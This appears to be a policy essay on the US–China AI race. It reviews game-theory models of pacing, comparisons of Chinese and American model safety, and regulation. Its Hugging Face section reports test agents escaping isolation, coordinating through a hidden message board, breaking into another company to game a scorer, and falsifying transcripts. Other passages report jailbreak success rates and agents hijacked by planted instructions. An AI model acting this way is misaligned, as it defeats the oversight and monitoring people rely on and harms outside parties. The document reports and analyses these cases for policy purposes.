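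Between the two cut-offs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5 again, and future profits discounted at 25% a year, the firms can tolerate a lag of about 3.2 years if the risk is 12% a year. At 10.5% they can tolerate only about eight months, and at 10% none. Pacing cannot last below the lower cut-off, however short the lag, but it can last with any lag above the upper one. Hidden progress is therefore most harmful when firms are only slightly better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten or remove the lag.

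Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging about transparency. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but doubted that anybody could enforce it. In the paper's model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

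The paper also covers the case where the rival might never stop. If each firm thinks this likely enough, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never stop. Faster detection can at first make stopping less likely, because each firm would rather wait and see the other stop first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

These results are compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because they concern a different kind of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and cannot respond to each other's choices afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rivals have slowed down, and can reward that by slowing down themselves. Ideally, then, a developer would reveal how fast it is going and perhaps not how far it has got, but an evaluator can hardly check one without learning the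 other.

Both papers model firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think that the results might also apply to the United States and China. They count a disaster only as the end of a firm's profits, and they note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily, as governments presumably should. But governments also care about relative power, and two states whose armies improve equally may gain nothing. That would make α and β equal, which the model rules out. If the same algebra still held, the lower cut-off would be zero, so two states would gain from pacing together at any level of risk. The upper cut-off would stay the same, and each state would have as much reason as before to race if it expected the other to race.

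### When the size of the disaster drops out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model a big enough danger makes firms slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that the size of the danger makes no difference to a race for AGI. Suppose the first to deploy AGI wins a prize V, the AI is safe with probability π, a disaster costs each player D, and deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

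- to the leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- to the follower: −(1 − π)D

Each player deploys if leading is better than following. The difference between the payoffs is πV − I, and D has cancelled out.

If V = 100, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each rushes to lead even though it expects to lose by deploying. If D is 10,000, the expected losses rise to 1,930 and 2,000, but the advantage of leading is still 70, so the greater danger doesn't slow either player. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, and its upper end rises to about 2,500 when D is 10,000.

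The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. The follower faces the same risk of disaster as the leader because somebody always deploys. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a player has to expect its rival to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the risk falls when the leading firm pauses, and disappears if both firms stay at the threshold.

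Suppose there is a chance q that the rival also waits, in which case nothing happens and both players get 0. With D = 1,000, a player loses 200(1 − q) on average by waiting and 130 by deploying first, so waiting is better if q is above 35%. With D = 10,000, waiting is better if q is above 3.5%. The worse the disaster, the less a player has to trust its rival. Tan's algebra is right, but it leaves out the case in which neither side builds, as the British railway memo did.

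Tan also considers a player that thinks it is safer than its rival. If it believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with only 0.7, it gains another D × (0.8 − 0.7) by leading, or 100 when D is 1,000. It would then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to keep its rival from going first. D does affect the decision in this case, but a player that fears disaster more will deploy sooner. This is a mathematical version of the argument for a lead by a cautious state. Tan calls it the "Saviour's Trap" because both sides can believe they are the safer one.

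A state's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and so should race to be first, is a trap only if the belief is wrong or if haste uses up the advantage. In the model, safety increases with research time, with diminishing returns. Under Tan's formula, a player that could reach a safety level of 0.8 would reach only about 0.7 if it cut its research time by a quarter. So a state that really is safer, at 0.8 against a rival's 0.7, loses its whole advantage if it deploys that much earlier to be first.

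Tan suggests sharing the prize. If the follower received half of it, nobody would gain by being first. In the example, the follower would need about 49% for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. That is a far bigger concession than sharing some medicines and economic growth. Monitoring the rival also helps early in the race, because a leader that knows its rival is far from finishing can take its time. But near the end it could backfire, because a follower that sees it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

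### Two states that race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of experts, and zero if it paused. Racing and being ahead each improve a state's chance of winning. The variable C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. When the winner takes everything, a C of 2 means that catastrophe is worse than losing by twice as much as a safe victory is better than losing.

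Their formulas give the cost at which each state would pause. These figures are for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part:

| | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

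When two states are level, both race if C is below 1.6, face a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause if it is above 8.9. When one state is ahead by 0.2, both race if C is below 1.4. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. If C is above 3.6, the leader would pause in any case and the follower then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other.

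A lead can therefore help or hurt. If C is 5, two level states might or might not manage to pause, but with a lead of 0.2, pausing is the only stable outcome. If C is 2, level states could pause if they trusted each other, but when one state leads, the other races. The leader still pauses, which cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5.7%, from 15% if both raced, because catastrophe can then happen only if the follower wins. But the pause also raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so whether it is an improvement depends on how bad a win by the follower would be.

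Pausing is easier when the prize is less decisive. If winning matters 30% less, the lower threshold for two evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the upper one falls from 8.9 to 5.9. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has a similar effect, because it makes a sprint less likely to succeed.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which could bring a moratorium closer. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their evidence is open letters, polls of Americans, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. It provides little information about China's view, which the table shows is the more important one if China is behind.

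The size of the gap also matters in two other models of states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the follower can agree to give up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

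Experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The planned tests found no significant effect on behaviour from either a higher maximum risk or a player's attitude to risk. In further analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one and after falling behind.

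The first pattern is fairly solid. The second is weak, despite the paper's title, because the effect of position after two safe choices was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test how people treat risks they impose on everyone.

### How much competition speeds things up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with coordination in a model of three American laboratories. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. In the main scenario, published in November, the laboratories get through this period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months if a common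 rule sets the pace for all three.

Gan compares how much one more month of delay reduces risk with what the decision-maker loses by waiting. Someone setting the pace for all three laboratories would accept another month if it lowered the total risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, the assumed monthly discount rate. Strictly, these figures refer to cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. A single racing laboratory counts only a third of the risk it creates, so it would require a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The prospect of losing a commercial prize to a faster rival adds another 7.5 points. The laboratory therefore keeps racing unless another month of delay would cut the risk by about 8.3 points, roughly 33 times the threshold for someone deciding for all three.

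| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one laboratory slows to the common-rule pace, the other two slow only slightly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. When speed is not limited, the benefit of stronger safety requirements is partly offset because laboratories respond by moving more compute into capability research. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord,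 which also does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

Under Amodei's rule, the row with a 12-month limit is the most relevant to a national lead. A year of delay under a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, so in this scenario a one-year lead would be well worth using for delay. The remaining improvement takes another 39 months, far longer than any lead that Anthropic or Aschenbrenner hopes for.

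Gan calls the scenario illustrative, and its main inputs are judgments. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes the group's figure of 40% under strict safety rules and assigns it to a 12-month pause, so the model partly assumes the benefit of delay. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumes that safety research keeps making progress during the delay. Without that progress, extra months would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, so laboratories would not choose to delay and a common rule would not require it.

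### What no model measures

No model measures how much a month of delay improves safety. Armstrong and colleagues let a team choose its level of safety directly, Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research in advance, and Gan works backwards from a forecast. So none of them tests the assumption behind Amodei's hopes for a slowdown, which is that alignment research is short of time rather than ideas.

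Enmity is just as uncertain. Nobody has measured how much Beijing would mind an American victory, or how much more it would mind after another data centre or round of chip controls. Whether a push to extend the lead makes the leader safer depends on the ratio of the lead (Δ) to enmity (e), but people who favour a push usually estimate only its effect on the lead.

The models also simplify what can go wrong. The main danger in all of them is a disaster that harms both sides alike, as loss of control probably would. Lasting tyranny appears only as part of the harm from losing, so the models leave out the danger of a dictator in the winning country. None of the main models includes the possibility that the follower bombs the leader's data centres.

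Most models of technology races assume that both sides have the same attitude to safety. In Tan's model, a player can believe that it is more careful than its rival, but this belief makes the player rush whether or not the belief is true. A real difference in caution between the United States and China could still matter, but evidence of that difference has to come from how the two countries behave.

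## Whether the United States and its allies are more cautious than China

A country can show caution in how its companies build and test AI models, what the law requires of them, and how its government uses the technology. It may be cautious in one of these respects but not in another. Company practices mainly affect the risks of misuse and loss of control, while government use mainly affects the risk of tyranny.

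### Tests of American and Chinese models

Anthropic's *2028* paper reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper does not identify the source of the count or give a matching figure for American labs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises. But Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites a broader analysis of 857 model releases as further evidence that safety reports had been rare in China. Developers published one with only 3.6% of the releases. Labs may run more tests than they publish, but outsiders can't check the unpublished ones.

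Tests of the models themselves are more direct evidence. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

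CAISI has a stake in the results because its duties include assessing "adversary AI systems" and helping to secure American leadership. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the companies' own services, so the results leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds for its customers. The test is therefore a poor guide to how DeepSeek treats those customers, but a realistic guide to misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can also run it without filters.

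Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies, found something similar. It monitors models from 15 developers around the world. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Google's models did not, so the result is weak evidence about American developers in general.

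Tests from 2026 gave more mixed results. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April, without naming the assessors, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under jailbreaks, and that no publicly known attack could hijack it. But GLM-5.2 never refused to develop working exploits when the request wasn't framed as malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. For this comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers.

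A joint British and American test of Moonshot's next major model followed two weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The test shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak and that it was less capable than the best American models. It does not show how the models' safeguards compare, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

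Refusal rates can also mislead. In *RefusalBench*, a small test on biological research, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Among them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also refused 91% of harmless prompts, while Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, refused 3%. So within months of the criticism of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model was the most restrictive of the nine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request made directly, but *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, got around its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time using methods that need little skill. One jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged, which suggests that DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known weakness.

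These results make it likely that Chinese models have been easier to misuse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still deceive its developers. Loss of control is the main danger a cautious leader is supposed to prevent.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than refusals. Seven experts, including the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Grades run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

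| Company | Home | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
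| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Without the top three, the American average drops to 0.99, not far above the Chinese average. Companies score higher on the index if they publish documents and answer its questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered it. The institute campaigns against racing to superintelligence, but that gives it no reason to favour either country.

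The last column matters most for loss of control. It grades plans and research for controlling very powerful AI, and the best grade is a D+. The reviewers called the leading companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". An American company that built such AI first would be starting from that level of preparation.

The order of the companies also suggests that they may differ because of their position in the race rather than their nationality. Companies that are behind often publish their models' weights to win users, and a published model is easier to misuse wherever it comes from. The French company Mistral does this and came last. The leaders can keep their models closed, hire large safety teams and test for months. Part of the American advantage may therefore come from being ahead, and a Chinese company that took the lead might adopt some of the same practices. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba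 already keeps the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious failure of control that any lab has disclosed happened at an American lab, despite American labs' better grades. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

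Nobody had told the agents to attack a company. Many had a task that was impossible because of a fault in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents also researched how to falsify their transcripts, and roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified actions. That is worrying because companies rely on such records to monitor their models.

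The company's conduct matters more for judging caution than the agents' conduct does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the company then restarted the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs and that the training had reinforced it.

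OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and tightened its monitoring. It also let METR and Redwood investigate, on terms that limited what they could learn. They had six days on the premises. OpenAI set the period and the questions, and could remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators took no payment and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. But they could not examine how OpenAI had handled the matter internally or whether its remedies were adequate, so the public must rely on the company's own account of both.

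The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in September in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Chen writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has a strong incentive to publicise American failures, but Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself. METR has documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

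No Chinese lab has disclosed anything comparable, but this is weak evidence that Chinese labs are safer. Their models are less capable, and until recently fewer outsiders were examining them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been operating since 2023. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government. The article also says that Chinese developers do not test rigorously or document their work.

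The incident weakens the case for trusting the leader, because the leader meets new dangers first. Precautions that would have been good enough for a weaker model failed against a stronger one, and OpenAI had some of the warning signs about six weeks before the attack. A defender of American labs can fairly say, though, that publishing an embarrassing failure shows caution.

### Recent changes in China

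Chinese companies became noticeably more careful in the autumn of 2026, after the evidence for the company grades had been collected. Tencent (2026) promised safety documentation for its Hy4 model, focusing on cyber and biological dangers. The resulting 81-page report included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. Wagner and Lindblad report in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, that ByteDance has a new safety department.

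Two companies also limited what their models can do. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent restricted the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This precaution suits models that anyone can download, because a user can remove a model's refusals fairly easily but must do more work to teach it something its developer left out.

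It is too early to know whether the change will last. Chinese companies have made promises before. AI Safety in China reported in early 2025 that 17 of them had endorsed a set of safety commitments, but that year only three leading labs had any results to show. In its monitoring for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

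Chinese officials now discuss loss of control openly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a standards committee working under China's internet regulator, warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. But it also makes promoting AI innovation and development the top priority. The level of concern also varies within the Chinese system. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in an earlier report because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

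Chinese state-linked bodies also test models, but reveal less than their Western counterparts. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes July 2025 tests of 15 Chinese models from three companies. CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that ran the tests, rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, but published most of its results without naming the models. A regulator might use such tests to make companies improve, but a foreign government can learn little from them about how cautious China is.

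### What the law requires

China has more binding national law on AI than the United States, though little of it deals with catastrophe. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules and, if the service could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The 2026 index adds that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and it describes leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" about the most advanced systems.

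Much of this law protects the ruling party. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The difference shows in CAISI's 2025 test, where DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did and, when jailbroken, complied with almost any malicious request.

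The 2023 rules also cover services offered to the public and leave out models that a company develops and uses internally, so they would not have covered a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The governance framework gives guidance on research and development, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version was not binding, though it might preview future standards. China's highest court has also issued an opinion on liability. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that somebody harmed by AI software has to show that the provider was at fault, and that the standard is stricter for physical AI such as robots. According to the commentary on the opinion, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI,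 but China has not passed one.

The United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and another would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The only binding safety rules at the time were the transparency laws of a few states, and national arrangements such as the White House Accord were voluntary.

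The US government can still stop a model. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, using export-control powers and citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The evidence about ordinary safety testing includes no comparable American intervention. The government has published no standard for using its power to stop models, so companies can't plan around it, and nothing obliges officials to use it.

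America's European allies have gone furthest in regulating AI by law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and it applies to American companies that sell there. Yet Europe's leading AI company came last in the company grades, and the EU has no company at the frontier. An argument based on the caution of "the United States and its allies" therefore combines European laws with American models. European caution makes a lead safer only to the extent that European law changes what American labs do before they build a system, and not only before they sell it in Europe.

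### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The case for a democratic lead depends on elections, courts and a free press keeping those in power from misusing AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has been the main public test of these checks so far. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic refused and lost the contract, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

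American courts have disagreed about whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that a federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

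An American company could refuse the military, say why in public and win in one court, which is a real difference from China. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks, and no Chinese lab has publicly refused such work. Alibaba and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI within the country. If lasting tyranny is the main worry, this evidence favours an American lead far more clearly than any of the model tests do.

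But the restraint in this case came from a supplier's terms of sale, and the government can find other suppliers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses but gradually dropped those bans, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Another reasonable objection to relying on Anthropic is that elected governments, not company founders, should decide how an army fights. This is also a good argument for putting the limits in law, so that neither generals nor chief executives could waive them.

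Anthropic's limits are also narrower than they may sound. The institute reports that Amodei was asked about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic can do little to enforce its limits if it doesn't know how the military uses its model.

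The appeals court's reasoning is troubling for the most powerful systems, because a government that treats any outside limit on its models as a security risk is unlikely to want an AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Critics of racing ask for such an AI as a safeguard against a coup. Checks inside the companies are also weak. The institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its own safety advisers, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives. The decisions of these few company leaders and the president matter more as America's lead grows.

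### Caution under pressure

A cautious state may become less cautious once it fears losing. American companies have already faced a milder form of this competitive pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some explicitly made their promises depend on what competitors do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms.

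American politicians have responded similarly. In September, when a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen, though he did favour "guardrails". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, also wanted guardrails but said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, and warned against losing America's edge. Anthropic blames such reluctance on a close race and could reply that a two-year lead would reduce it. Nobody has tested that, and Trump treated America's existing lead as a reason to keep going.

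Pressure can also make companies more cautious. OpenAI delayed training runs after the Hugging Face attack, which also helped to persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon brought the danger to public attention in September, when he resigned from Anthropic and charged that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His former colleague Evan Hubinger defended Anthropic's intentions but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If he is right, Anthropic, the most highly graded company in the world, would need much more than good intentions to use a lead safely.

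China's caution is harder to predict because no Chinese lab has led the field. Thorbecke and *China won't win the AI race* both predict that the party's concern for its own power will make it wary of autonomous machines. This is plausible, and Chinese labs have followed political rules closely when Beijing enforced them. But a government that puts development first might relax its safety rules if they kept China behind, and an official who doubted that decision would have no independent court or newspaper to turn to. The party could probably order a slowdown at every Chinese lab, or cancel one, faster than Congress could pass a law.

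## How China responds and how long a lead lasts

Chinese AI companies have stayed close behind American ones since 2023. Supporters and critics of racing disagree about why, and about whether this would continue if America slowed down.

### What China is trying to build

Chinese state plans mostly concern the use of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting of party leaders that China should become self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI+ Initiative, a plan to put AI into science, industry, public services and government. Its main targets are for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

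*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It reports that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing. This fits the view that China wants broad adoption more than superintelligence, because factories need small, cheap models, though a government can want both.

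China's spending also suggests that it is a serious competitor but is not staking everything on AI. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, compared with the nearly $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. However, modest spending is weak evidence of modest ambition here, since Chinese companies spend less on computing partly because they can't buy the chips they want. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

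The companies' aims are higher than the state's. The heads of several have said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu of Alibaba called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such talk attracts investors and staff in China as it does in the United States, so what the companies build is better evidence of their aims. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts that at almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. A company that wanted only cheap tools for factories would have little reason to build a model that large, except perhaps to help train smaller ones. Anthropic also reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which makes more sense for a company competing at the frontier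 than for one that wants its models widely used.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argued that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, had few or no military links, and concentrated on civilian applications. If Anthropic is right that the Chinese military now buys DeepSeek models, part of this is out of date. But an army's use of AI to coordinate drones does not mean it is trying to build superintelligence.

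The evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that some in China are pursuing the most powerful AI. It is much weaker evidence that China as a country has decided to race to superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues doubted. A state programme on the scale that Aschenbrenner predicted would have to gather scarce chips from competing companies, and there is no public sign of this. Probably several Chinese companies want superintelligence, while the state wants adoption and self-reliance and lets the companies pursue their goal. If so, Beijing has yet to decide whether to race, and American behaviour could affect its decision.

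### How Beijing has reacted to pressure

The United States imposed its first sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Later rules changed the performance limits, added more equipment and covered many more Chinese companies, according to the Cairo Review. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. The Trump administration lifted that ban within months, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. In November 2026 it announced new restrictions, two days before a summit where Trump and Xi expected to meet.

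China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, launched the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 in 2015, and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, all before the 2022 controls. Anthropic cites the fund and the strategy to argue that the controls did not cause China's push for its own chips. The controls did not start that push, but they may have strengthened it. America had also restricted sales to Huawei, the company at the centre of the push, since 2019, so China was already under American pressure in the years just before 2022.

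China's main responses since 2022 have been these:

- **Replacing American chips.** Huawei has been trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China.
- **Getting around the controls.** Companies have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained on the outputs of American models.
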